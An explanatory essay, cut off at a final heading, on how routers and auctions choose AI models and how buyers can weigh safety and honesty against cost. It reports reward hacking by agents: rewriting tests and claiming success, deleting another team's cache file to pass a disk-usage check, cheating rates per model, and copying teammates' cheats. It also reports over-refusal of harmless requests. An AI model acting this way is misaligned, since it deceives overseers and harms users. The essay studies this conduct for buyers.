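# How automated model selection should weigh reliability and safety against cost

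## How software picks a model and what it knows about each one

In automated model selection, software decides which AI model handles a piece of work. Companies that build on AI can now reach hundreds of models through a single connection, at very different prices, and many of their requests do not need the best one. A router is a program that reads each request and sends it to one of these models. Fortune (2026) reported that companies use routers to get the best mix of cost, speed and performance at each step of an agent's work, and that some put the saving at up to 30%. Other buyers use a buying agent, which is an AI agent that selects and pays for models, tools or services on their behalf.

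Safety and honesty are missing from that list of cost, speed and performance. A buyer could add them to the rule, but the firms that sell models can often work out how the software chooses and adjust to it. If a firm loses traffic because its price is too high, it will cut the price, which is what the buyer wanted. If it loses traffic because of a poor safety score, it will try to raise the score, either by making the model safer or by finding a way to score higher without doing so. A good selection rule makes the seller better off improving the model than raising only its score.

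### Routing, cascading and the choice of provider

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two ways of matching requests to models. In routing, the software chooses once per request, usually before any model has answered. In cascading, it tries a small, cheap model first, estimates how good the answer is, and sends the request to a larger model only if the answer looks poor. Production systems often combine the two.

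A router has to predict how well each model would do on a new request. One system in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, IRT-Router, uses a statistical method from school examinations. It estimates each model's ability and each query's difficulty, then uses these to calculate the probability that a given model will answer correctly. It combines that probability with the model's cost to get a score, and sends the query to the model with the highest score. Another system, PORT, instead looks up similar past queries and checks how well each model did on them and how much it cost.

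A cascade needs less foresight because the software checks the first model's actual answer before turning to a fallback. Suppose the first model costs 2 cents, the fallback costs 40 cents, and one answer in ten goes to the fallback. The average cost is then 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6 cents. The saving depends on the check between the two models, because the buyer keeps any bad answers that pass it. When the model is an agent that acts on files or accounts, the check comes after the action, so escalating to a better model does not restore a deleted database, for example.

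Choosing a provider is separate from choosing a model. A provider is a firm that serves a model for payment, whether or not it built the model. When a developer publishes a model's files, any firm with the hardware can host it, so several providers may sell the same model at different prices. OpenRouter, which Fortune describes as a marketplace and gateway to hundreds of models, operates in this market. Speed and outages matter as well as price. TrueFoundry's gateway, for example, keeps an ordered list of targets and moves to the next one when a request fails. Comparing providers on these terms assumes that they all deliver the same thing for a given model, which is not always true.

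Moslem and Kelleher divide what the software knows when it chooses a model into the query, data about the available models, signals from a response (such as the model's confidence), and feedback that builds up over time. Their examples of data about models are cost, latency and domain specialization. Some cascades filter inputs and outputs for safety, which is different from preferring a model because it does less harm.

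### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (30 September 2026) describes a working router. Cloudflare runs a large internet network, and its AI Gateway passes customers' requests on to models. A classifier on that network, a program that sorts inputs into categories, rates each request as it arrives. The router then balances expected output quality against token cost. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence, which is how far a request relies on what came before it. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, at a third of the cost.

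So ten more tasks in every hundred fail, and the bill drops by two thirds. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a failure costs the buyer, which the benchmark doesn't measure. LiteLLM, which makes a competing gateway, ran a similar test of its own router on 8,399 prompts. The router got 68.6% right at $2.15 per thousand prompts, while Claude Opus 5 on its own got 78.5% right at $8.45. Per thousand prompts, the router saves $6.30 and produces 99 more wrong answers, which is about six cents saved for each extra wrong answer. A buyer who loses more than that on each wrong answer would have done better to use Opus 5 for everything.

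Savings also depend on the type of work. In LiteLLM's simulations, the router cut costs by about 65% on general consumer chat and by 20% on conversations full of code, where more requests needed the expensive model. This may partly explain why the companies in Fortune's report see smaller savings than vendors measured in their benchmarks.

Stakes is the item on Cloudflare's list that comes closest to safety, but it describes the request rather than the model. A high score means that a mistake would matter, but the router still needs other information to determine which model is least likely to make one. InfoQ notes that practitioners have also said it is unclear how stakes carry through a long agent session. The message that triggers a risky action may be only "yes, go ahead", which looks trivial to a classifier that reads it alone. TrueFoundry addresses this by keeping a conversation at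 the highest model tier it has reached, so that later classifications never lower it. However, if an outage makes the gateway fall back to a lower-tier model, the gateway records the lower tier for that conversation.

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* tested whether these classifiers measure anything useful by comparing two of the company's routers with a shuffled control, which spends the same money but assigns requests to models at random. The router that uses the meaning of the request beat the control, but the one that estimates complexity with fixed rules did not beat it significantly. At the same saving of about 58%, the meaning-based router got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and the rule-based one got 71. The test was small and run by an interested party, but it used the right control, and buyers should ask any router's vendor for the same comparison.

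### Reliability, safety and honesty

"Quality" in these systems mostly means giving correct answers. Buyers need to separate that from two other properties, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Reliability is how consistently a model completes a task correctly across repeated runs and small changes in the request. For example, a model that reads totals off invoices has a reliability problem if it gets the same invoice right nine times and wrong the tenth, or if it fails when the supplier moves the total to another corner of the page.

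Safety is how rarely a model causes serious harm to the buyer or others while doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This freed the space, so the agent would have passed a test that measured only disk usage.

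Honesty can refer to a model or to its provider. A model is honest if it truthfully reports its own failures and shortcuts. A coding agent is dishonest if it cannot make a program pass its tests, rewrites the tests so that they pass, and then announces that everything works. A provider is honest if its published attributes are true. A published attribute is anything a buyer can read about a model before buying, such as its price, a test score, a safety rating or a description. A provider that sells a cut-down copy of a model under the full model's name is dishonest, even if the model's own reports are truthful.

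A model's other failures do less harm when it reports them honestly. If an unreliable model admits that it has failed, the buyer can retry or escalate, and loses a few cents and some time. If it hides the failure, a cascade gets no signal to escalate, and the bad work moves on to the next step. Hidden failures are also hard to count. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving, has 622 under destructive actions but only 87 under metric spoofing and 45 under test tampering. Destructive actions may in fact be more common, but missing files are also easier to notice than faked results, which people can report only if they catch them.

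### Price per token and cost per completed task

Providers mostly charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Comparing models by price per token can mislead, because they use different numbers of tokens for the same job and succeed at different rates. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic put the saving on a typical workload at about 40%, because the newer model also needs fewer tokens to finish. Together, the two percentages imply about a quarter fewer tokens, ignoring separate discounts on stored text.

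A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per success. Arize, which sells tools for testing AI systems, compared ten models on both measures, dividing cost per attempt by pass rate to get cost per success. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $0.288 per attempt and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $0.494, but Flash passed 23% of the time and Sonnet 49%, so each success cost $1.23 with Flash and $1.01 with Sonnet. The open model gpt-oss-120b passed only 33% of the time, but its attempts were cheap enough that each success cost about five cents.

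That division is valid only if someone notices every failure and retries, and if a failure has no consequences beyond the wasted attempt. Neither condition holds for the agent in the build cache.

Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Cloudflare points out in another post that an agent might chain ten model calls to finish one task, and a single failed call can then cause later ones to fail. If every call must succeed and each does so 99% of the time, the task succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with about 74% when each call succeeds 97% of the time.

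### Rules for awarding the work

Public procurement and auction theory have names for the main ways a buyer can weigh attributes other than price. A scoring rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that combines price and other attributes into one number used to pick the winner. IRT-Router's combination of predicted success and cost is an example. A floor is a minimum level of an attribute that an offer must reach before its price is considered. Something like a floor already exists in commercial gateways. Techzine reports that in the data company Snowflake's gateway, administrators decide which models and providers users may reach, and the gateway then shifts traffic among those as price or performance changes.

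In a reverse auction, sellers compete to supply a buyer, and lower prices or better scores win. A router that compares posted prices comes close to running one, since a provider can get more traffic by cutting its price.

The buyer also has to decide what to pay the winner. If it pays what the winner asked, each seller has a reason to ask for more than its cost and to guess how much more it can ask and still win. Under second-price payment, the buyer instead pays the winner what the runner-up's offer implies. If two providers offer the same model, one at 30 cents and the other at 40, the first wins and receives 40 cents. Its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so its best bid is its true cost. Asking for more could only lose it profitable work, and asking for less could only win it work at a loss.

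The same idea extends to offers that differ in quality. Suppose the buyer values one seller's work at 50 cents and the seller asks 10, while it values a rival's work at 60 cents and the rival asks 40. If the score is value minus price, the first seller wins with 40 against the rival's 20. The buyer pays it 30 cents, the price at which its score would equal the rival's. This protects the buyer against inflated prices but not against overstated quality, because the values of 50 and 60 cents depend on what the buyer believes about each seller's work. A seller that can inflate that belief will win more often and collect more when it does.

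### What a buyer can read today

Prices, speeds and capability scores are easy to find. Data on safety and honesty are scarcer, and Faisal notes that most of what is public comes from the developers themselves. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 as an independent source. Of its 17 benchmarks, the most relevant to model selection measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. This is usually called reward hacking, a term that NIST, the US standards agency, uses for models that settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training.

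The test puts each model through 25 scenarios spread over 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. By Faisal's account cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It published results for 20 models, including these:

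| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test, those whose files the developer has published, fell between 16.6% and 44.1%.

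The cheating rates differ enough to matter to any buyer, but small gaps in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the 0.3-point difference between Astra and Sol is too small to justify choosing one over the other. A low price does not by itself mean that a model is unsafe, and a router that used price to judge safety would be wrong about both Sol and Opus 5.5. Sol is the cheaper of the two OpenAI models, and it cheated less than every other developer's models in the test. Opus 5.5 has a lower price per token than Opus 5 and less than a third of its cheating rate.

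A single cheating rate also covers only part of safety, and it mixes the two properties defined above, since tampering with a scorer is mainly a failure of honesty and destroying another team's file is a failure of safety. Models also rank differently on other tests. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A buyer whose agents mostly read web pages written by strangers might reasonably give that test more weight than the one on cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has published rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers are also among its customers, since they buy private evaluations from it.

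How well a test score predicts a model's behavior in use is disputed. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning for high-stakes work. But in Vaid's (2026) experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Even a buying agent that reads the scores correctly may depart from the rule its owner set.

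### Three invented models

Models A, B and C below, and all their figures, are invented to compare selection rules on the same numbers. All three can do the same task. "Serious harm" means something like losing a customer's records. It counts separately from failure because a model can finish a task correctly and still do damage along the way.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $0.02 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
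| Failure rate | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Serious harm | 1 in 500 tasks | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Bill for a million tasks | $20,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Failures in a million tasks | 80,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious harms in a million tasks | 2,000 | 200 | 50 |

Arize's method gives a cost per completed task of 2.2 cents for A, 10.3 cents for B and 40.4 cents for C, which barely changes the comparison. A router that minimised this cost would send every task to A, despite 2,000 serious harms per million tasks, because the calculation does not count harms.

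The table also lists the true rates, which no real buyer knows. A buyer who tried each model on 500 tasks would expect to see one serious harm from A and would probably see none from B or C. The chance of seeing none from A either is more than one in three.

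## Setting a minimum safety standard and buying the cheapest model that meets it

One way to protect safety is to stop trading it against price. The buyer sets a minimum safety standard, rules out every model that fails it and buys the cheapest of the rest. Suppose the standard for three hypothetical models, A, B and C, is at most one serious harm in 1,000 tasks. A causes one in 500, so it fails. B and C both pass, and the buyer chooses B because it costs 10 cents and C costs 40. With a limit of one in 10,000, B fails too, and the buyer has to pay 40 cents for C.

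A's price has no effect on either result. Even if its seller cut the price from 2 cents to zero, A would not be selected, whereas a rule that trades safety against price might select A if the discount were large enough.

A floor is also easy to audit. An inspector only needs to know which model did a task and whether that model met the floor at the time. The buyer also doesn't have to put a dollar value on a lost customer record, which many organizations would rather not write down. But the choice of floor still implies a value. Over a million tasks, C costs $300,000 more than B and causes 150 fewer serious harms. Ignoring the difference in ordinary failures, a buyer who picks the stricter limit pays $2,000 for each serious harm avoided.

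US government agencies call this method "lowest price technically acceptable". The Air Force used it for a $21.5 million contract to sort mail in Germany, arguing that the requirements were simple and well defined, poor performance carried little risk, and performance above the minimum had no appreciable value (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Congress has banned the method for protective equipment whose failure could cause combat casualties. Under US defense purchasing rules (*Subpart 215.1*), officials must also avoid it as far as practicable for IT and cybersecurity services, which are much closer than mail sorting to what AI agents do. These restrictions probably exist largely because quality above the minimum is valuable in such purchases, and a buyer using this method would get it only by luck.

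### An auction among the providers that pass

A floor requires a measurement of each provider, and the buyer may not have one when it starts buying. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, propose a platform that measures providers while it buys from them. A user sends a long stream of similar tasks, and the platform grades each answer between 0 and 1. A provider's quality is its average grade, and the floor is a minimum average. The platform first gives every provider one task at a fixed maximum price. For each later task it goes through these steps:

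1. Every provider bids a price.
2. For each provider, the platform computes the average grade so far and a confidence radius, which is how far that average might plausibly lie from the provider's true quality. With N providers, m graded tasks from this one, and an accepted probability δ of being wrong, the radius is √(ln(2π²Nm²/3δ) / 2m). It shrinks as m grows.
3. The platform adds the radius to the average. Providers whose total reaches the floor form the qualified set.
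4. If any qualified provider has had fewer tasks than a slowly rising quota, the platform picks one such provider at random and pays it the maximum price.
5. Otherwise, the platform lowers each qualified provider's bid by the radius times the maximum price, which favors providers with short records, and gives the task to the lowest adjusted bid.
6. It pays the winner the highest bid that would still have won, up to the maximum price. Then it grades the answer and updates the average.

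When all providers have equally long records, the adjustments cancel out and step 6 is an ordinary second-price payment. In the paper's example, two providers list prices of 6 and 7 cents per token, but their costs are 1 and 4 cents. At list prices, the user pays 6 cents. In the auction, the second provider can't profitably bid below 4 cents, so the first wins and receives 4 cents.

Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that a provider who doesn't know its rivals' costs, or how many tasks remain, gets its best guaranteed profit by bidding its current estimate of its own cost. If every provider does this, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of tasks going to the cheapest qualified provider approaches 100%, and the average payment approaches the second-lowest cost among qualified providers. The number of tasks that go to providers below the minimum standard stays under a fixed limit,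 whatever the providers bid and however long the stream runs. Providers can sometimes gain by bidding dishonestly, as in a constructed case where one bids high for two rounds, but Rontogiannis and colleagues show that the possible gain per task shrinks toward zero.

They tested the platform on simulated providers serving Llama and Qwen models, using recorded answers to school math problems and graduate science questions. Each run had 70,000 tasks. They estimated costs by assuming that listed prices include a 25% markup. By the end, at least 96% of tasks went to the cheapest qualified provider. The user's price depended on the runner-up. On the science questions, the two qualified providers had similar costs, and the platform paid 10% less than the best listed price. On the math problems, the winner's nearest qualified rival was much more expensive, and the platform paid 51% more than the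 listed price.

A stricter floor can raise the price in the same way, by removing competitors. Suppose A, B and C bid their listed prices and have equally long records. With no floor, A wins and receives B's bid, 10 cents. With a limit of one harm in 1,000, B wins and receives C's bid, 40 cents. With a limit of one in 10,000, C has no competitor left and receives the maximum price.

This approach depends on the platform grading answers reliably. The paper recommends it for repetitive, high-volume work such as coding tasks with automated tests. Safety is harder to grade. A grader can miss harms like the one in the build cache, and a leaked customer record may go unnoticed until months after the payment. If the grader misses half of A's serious harms, A's measured rate is one in 1,000, and A passes the minimum safety standard.

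### Optimistic and pessimistic floors

Step 3 resolves uncertainty in providers' favor. With five providers, a 5% error level and 1,000 graded tasks, the radius is about 0.10, so a provider that has averaged 0.90 still passes a floor of 0.99, even though it has failed one task in ten and the floor allows one in a hundred.

The optimistic rule is sensible for math problems because wrong answers do little harm and the rule almost never excludes a provider that meets the floor. However, it can be slow to exclude one that doesn't. On the science questions, the platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude a model whose quality was only 0.037 below the floor.

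Safety floors involve much smaller gaps. Suppose the platform buys from A, B and C, and grades each task 1 if it causes no serious harm and 0 if it does. A's quality is then 0.998, and a limit of one harm in 1,000 is a floor of 0.999. To exclude A, the platform needs a radius below 0.001, which takes about 20 million tasks from A alone. A would cause about 40,000 serious harms in that time, and as the cheapest provider it would get most of the work. The platform needs so many tasks partly because the formula works for any grade between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the fact that harms are rare. A test designed for rare events would catch A much sooner, after about 5,000 tasks, though the buyer would already have suffered about ten serious harms. If A's true rate were one in 1,000, ten or more harms in that many tasks would happen only about 3% of the time.

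A safety floor should subtract the radius from a provider's safety estimate instead of adding it, so that a provider qualifies only if its pessimistic estimate meets the floor. The platform will then rarely admit an unsafe provider, but it will reject some safe ones that don't yet have enough evidence to qualify. When the potential harm is a deleted database, rejecting a safe provider is usually less harmful than admitting an unsafe one.

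A minimum safety standard is hardest on new entrants. A provider with perfect grades on 1,000 tasks has a pessimistic estimate of about 0.90, so it fails a floor of 0.99. With the platform's radius, it would need roughly 150,000 perfect grades in a row. A bound designed for rare failures reduces this to about 300, which is manageable, but a newcomer can't do live work until it meets the floor, so somebody has to pay for separate tests. In the platform as designed, users pay for exploration. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest that providers could share that cost, since they typically have more money than users. A large developer could easily afford it, but a small hosting firm might not enter the market at all. Past results can shorten the wait for established suppliers, which widens their lead over newcomers.

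Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, tested selection without a pessimistic bound. They used recorded benchmark results to build menus of routing policies, which decide which model answers each request and when to decline. A contract capped the error rate on answered requests and set a minimum share of requests to answer. The researchers checked every policy on an audit sample and chose the cheapest one that passed. On new requests, the chosen policy broke the contract in 32% of deployments.

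Cheap policies tend to sit close to the limit, and some of them pass the audit by luck. Choosing the cheapest that passed tends to pick out the lucky ones. Choosing a policy on one sample and checking it on another helped only a little, and 21% still failed. Margins helped much more:

| Rule for choosing a policy | Share of cases with a deployment | Deployments that broke the contract |
|---|---|---|
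| Cheapest that passes the audit | 92% | 32% |
| Must pass by 5 points | 88% | 7% |
| Must pass by 10 points | 86% | 1.8% |
| Pessimistic bound plus 5 points | 86% | 0.7% |

When the aim was to minimize average cost, the last rule's policies cost about 2.4 times as much per request as the cheapest passing ones, although the two rules deployed in somewhat different cases. A buyer without a statistician could get most of the benefit from the plain 10-point margin. With four times as much audit data, the pessimistic rule deployed more often, failed less and chose cheaper policies. In a second experiment, with routers that learn from the text of each request, it deployed nothing on two of the ten benchmarks. The contracts in both experiments allowed error rates of 30% or more, so a minimum standard for rare harms would need far more evidence than these audits had.

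### How many clean runs a floor needs

If a model causes serious harm with probability p on each task, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A buyer who sees no harm in n tasks can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

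The buyer needs 29,956 clean runs to certify a limit of one in 10,000, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The largest of the eight public test suites in that paper has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result on it shows only that the rate is below about one in 700. That would rule out a model as dangerous as A, but it would not establish even the looser of the two limits.

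A safe model can also easily fail such a test, because one harm is enough to spoil a clean run. For the three invented models, the chances of passing are:

| Limit | Clean runs needed | A passes | B passes | C passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.2% | 55% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | almost never | 0.2% | 22% |

The test reliably rejects A, but it also rejects C more than three-quarters of the time, even though C is twice as safe as the stricter limit requires. A longer test that tolerates a few harms is fairer. If the buyer runs 200,000 tasks and accepts up to 12 harms, C passes about 79% of the time and a model exactly at the limit passes about 4%. At 40 cents a task, the longer test costs $80,000 for one version of one model.

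These figures assume independent tasks, but test prompts often come in families built from the same template. Kaur gives a standard correction. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one, so the number of clean runs required rises from 30,000 to about 100,000. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run per prompt gave the wrong verdict on about 7.5% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Running the same prompts again corrects those verdicts but doesn't make up for the lack of independent prompts, because it adds little information about other requests.

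A clean run is also evidence of safety only if the test would have detected harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the search was. Searching more effectively for harm can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur considers a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harm, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign provoked no harm, the result would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list used to decide whether the harm rate is one in 1,000 or half that. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and few developers publish the figures needed to calculate them for real campaigns.

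Testing is impractical for much rarer harms. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a well-trained model that might produce one unsafe output in a million. Ruling out a higher rate would take three million clean runs. Kaur argues that evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. For a buyer, that could mean restricting what the agent can delete or send.

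### When the requests change

A model can meet a minimum standard on average and still do much worse on some tasks. Suppose B causes all its serious harms on refund requests, which make up a tenth of the tasks. Its overall rate is one in 5,000, but its rate on refunds is one in 500, the same as A's overall rate. *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (2025) makes this point about statistical guarantees for routers, which can hold on average while allowing larger error rates for particular inputs or groups. If refunds grow to half of the traffic, B's overall rate rises to one in 1,000 even if the model doesn't change.

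Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how badly safety comparisons break down when the requests change. The "floor" in their title is the harm level of the model that turns out to be safest after testing, not a minimum standard. No buyer could have picked that model in advance, so comparing routers with it makes them look worse than they are.

Their main dataset, from the public benchmark HELM Safety, has 44 models' answers to 393 requests in seven categories of harm. An answer counts as harmful if either of two AI judges marked it as harmful. The researchers picked the safest model on four fifths of the requests, scored it on the remaining fifth, and compared its score with that of the model that turned out to be safest on that fifth. They repeated this with many smaller pools of models.

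When the requests were split at random, choosing a model in advance was only slightly less safe than choosing in hindsight. The chosen model's harm rate was 0.3 percentage points higher than that of the hindsight choice in pools of two models, and about 3 points higher with all 44. When whole categories were held out, so that the test requests were of a new kind, the gap grew to 4.5 and 11.3 points, respectively. With all 44 models, the one that had looked safest gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the new requests, although each time the pool contained a model that gave none. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against instructions hidden in the material they read, the gap in small pools rose from at most 0.4 points to almost 3.

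The size of the effect varies a lot. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the main test set in advance. With all 44 HELM models, the gap falls from 11.3 points to 1.2 if only one of the two judges is counted. Copyright requests also account for much of the HELM result. Even so, a buyer who certifies a model on familiar requests should not assume it is certified for unfamiliar ones. Holding out whole categories during testing gives a more realistic estimate than a random split, and the buyer should test the model again before using it for a new kind of work.

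Choosing a model separately for each request did not solve the problem. In 82% to 91% of cases with held-out categories, the safety router sent every new request to the model the buyer would have picked anyway. On AgentDojo, even a perfect router choosing before the agent started work would have reduced harm by at most two points. A buyer who approves one safe model and uses it for everything therefore loses little compared with using a router, at least on these benchmarks.

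A floor on harm alone can also favor models that refuse too much. In Bhatti and Vaddina's data, the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. The buyer can guard against this by also setting a floor on useful answers. The auction platform can handle several floors at once with little extra evidence. With three criteria instead of one, the radius in the earlier example rises only from 0.101 to 0.103.

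### No reward above the floor

Once a model meets the standard, making it safer earns its seller nothing. Suppose a new model, D, causes one serious harm in 1,001 tasks and costs 9.9 cents per task. Under a limit of one in 1,000, the buyer chooses D over B. Over a million tasks, the buyer saves $1,000 but suffers about 800 more serious harms. B's developer now has a reason to spend less on safety and compete with D on price. If other sellers do the same, most models will end up barely meeting the standard, and any error in measuring their safety will let some pass that exceed the limit.

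Setting different minimum standards for different kinds of work can restore some of the reward for extra safety. A buyer might allow at most one serious harm per 1,000 routine tasks and one per 10,000 high-stakes tasks. If 100,000 of a million tasks are high-stakes, the buyer would use C for those and B for the rest. Compared with using B for everything, this raises the bill from $100,000 to $130,000 and cuts the expected number of serious harms on the high-stakes tasks from 20 to 5. C's developer earns something for its extra safety, and B's developer has a reason to try to meet the stricter standard.

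This depends on sorting the tasks correctly, which is hard in long agent sessions. Each stricter grade also needs its own evidence, and a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many clean runs to verify. Between grades, developers again have no incentive to improve, so a developer gains nothing by reducing its model's harm rate from one in 2,000 to one in 5,000.

Adding more grades narrows those gaps, and with enough grades the rule starts to resemble a continuous score. According to auction theory, a well-chosen score serves the buyer better than a floor alone, but a buyer can also use both. In an extension of their platform, Rontogiannis and colleagues keep every floor and add a money penalty for attributes such as slow answers or high energy use, so that qualified providers compete on price plus penalty. The same formula could charge for each expected harm above the floor. A would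 still be excluded at any price, and B would beat D if the charge exceeded about $1.25 per harm.

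## Combining price and safety in one weighted score

Many US highway agencies choose a firm to repair a busy road by adding its price to the number of days it says it needs, multiplied by what each day of roadwork costs drivers in lost time. The lowest total wins. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) reports that by 2003, 38 states did this for large projects where time was critical. A firm that can save a day for less than the daily charge lowers its total by doing so, however fast it already is. If the agency instead set a floor on speed, the firm would gain nothing by exceeding it.

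A buyer of AI models can weigh safety against price by scoring each offer as the value of its quality minus its price. Economists use "quality" for anything other than price that the buyer cares about, so it can include safety as well as correct answers. Yeon-Koo Che worked out how sellers respond to such a rule in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993), and most later work builds on his model.

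### How sellers choose quality under a score

Suppose a seller needs a score of t to win, and the score is the buyer's value for quality q, V(q), minus the price. The seller can then charge V(q) − t. Its profit is V(q) − c(q) − t, where c(q) is its cost of providing that quality. A tougher rival raises t, which lowers the profit by the same amount at every level of quality. The seller therefore chooses the quality at which V(q) − c(q) is largest, whoever its rivals are, and competes by cutting its price. A developer in this position needs to know only the published rule and its own costs to decide how safe to make a model.

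For example, suppose a buyer values quality at 10 per unit. One seller can provide quality q at a cost of q²/2, and a second can provide it at a cost of q². As with second-price payment, the winner has to match only the runner-up's score. The first seller's best quality is 10, because any further unit would cost it more than 10 to provide. The second seller's best quality is 5, which costs it 25 and is worth 50 to the buyer, so its best possible score is 25. The first seller wins, delivers quality worth 100 and charges 75, which leaves the buyer a surplus (value minus price) of 25.

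If a buyer sets a quality floor and picks the lowest price, the winning seller will offer quality exactly at the floor. With a floor of 5, the first seller wins and is paid 25, the second seller's cost, and the buyer's surplus is again 25. With a floor of 3 the surplus is 21, and with a floor of 8 it is 16. The floor gives the buyer as much surplus as the score only if the buyer sets it at the runner-up's best quality, which depends on costs the buyer can't see.

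Asker and Cantillon prove that a buyer who scores offers by how much it truly values them does better on average than one who sets minimum standards and chooses on price. With minimum standards, every seller offers the same quality, but scoring leads each seller to offer the quality that suits its own costs, which creates at least as much value and usually more.

Asker and Cantillon call it essential to assume that the buyer can verify quality well enough to base a contract on it. Days of roadwork and a model's response time are easy to verify, but a rate of one serious harm in 10,000 tasks is not, because confirming it takes about 30,000 runs without a serious harm. If the score covers only the attributes that are easy to verify, sellers have a reason to move effort away from the others. If it also covers attributes that sellers can manipulate, the buyer has to decide how far to trust them.

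### Why a buyer might reward quality at less than its value

In the example, the buyer can do better by understating how much it values quality. If it announces a weight of 8 per unit instead of 10, the first seller delivers a quality of 8. The second seller's best score falls to 16, so the first seller charges 64 − 16 = 48. The buyer still values each unit at 10, so it gets quality worth 80 for 48.

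| Weight per unit | Quality | Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 6.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.1 |

For any weight w, the buyer's surplus is 10w − ¾w², which is highest when w is about 6.7. The first seller's cost advantage over its rival grows with quality, and that advantage lets it charge more than its cost. Asking for less quality shrinks the advantage. If the buyer lowers the weight from 10 to 8, it loses quality worth 20 but pays 27 less. Che found more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, the best score for the buyer rewards quality at less than its true value to the buyer.

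This is harder in practice than in the example. To find the best weight, the buyer needs to know something about the sellers' costs, whereas a weight of 10 requires it to know only its own values. The buyer also has to stick to the announced weight after the auction. At a weight of 8, it would still want to pay for a ninth unit of quality, which is worth 10 to it and costs the seller 8.5. If sellers expect the buyer to reopen the deal, the low weight no longer helps it. Asker and Cantillon suggest that a private buyer could sign a contract to use the announced rule and have an outside auditor enforce it.

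Che's sellers also differ only in the cost of providing quality, whereas an AI developer might have high fixed costs but be able to add safety monitoring cheaply, or the reverse. Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, allowed for both kinds of cost and found that a simple score is then no longer the best procedure. The best procedure is complicated and depends on details such as the number of sellers. On average, the best scoring auction captured over two thirds of what a buyer could gain by using the best procedure instead of an efficient auction. Bargaining with sellers one at a time often did worse than the efficient auction. A buyer therefore loses fairly little by using a simple score, provided that quality is verifiable.

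However, the case for a low weight rests only on the buyer's gain. Suppose that each unit of quality also spares other people, such as customers whose records an agent might leak, harm worth 5. Lowering the weight from 10 to 6.7 would then gain the buyer 8.3 but cause those people 16.7 in harm. A buyer who counted both their own gain and that harm would set the weight at 10. A weight of 15 would maximize the total gain to everyone, including the seller. So Che's result doesn't justify giving safety less weight than it should have when someone else bears the harm. The highway agencies already count harm to others, since they base their daily charge on drivers' time.

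### Linear scores and price-quality ratios

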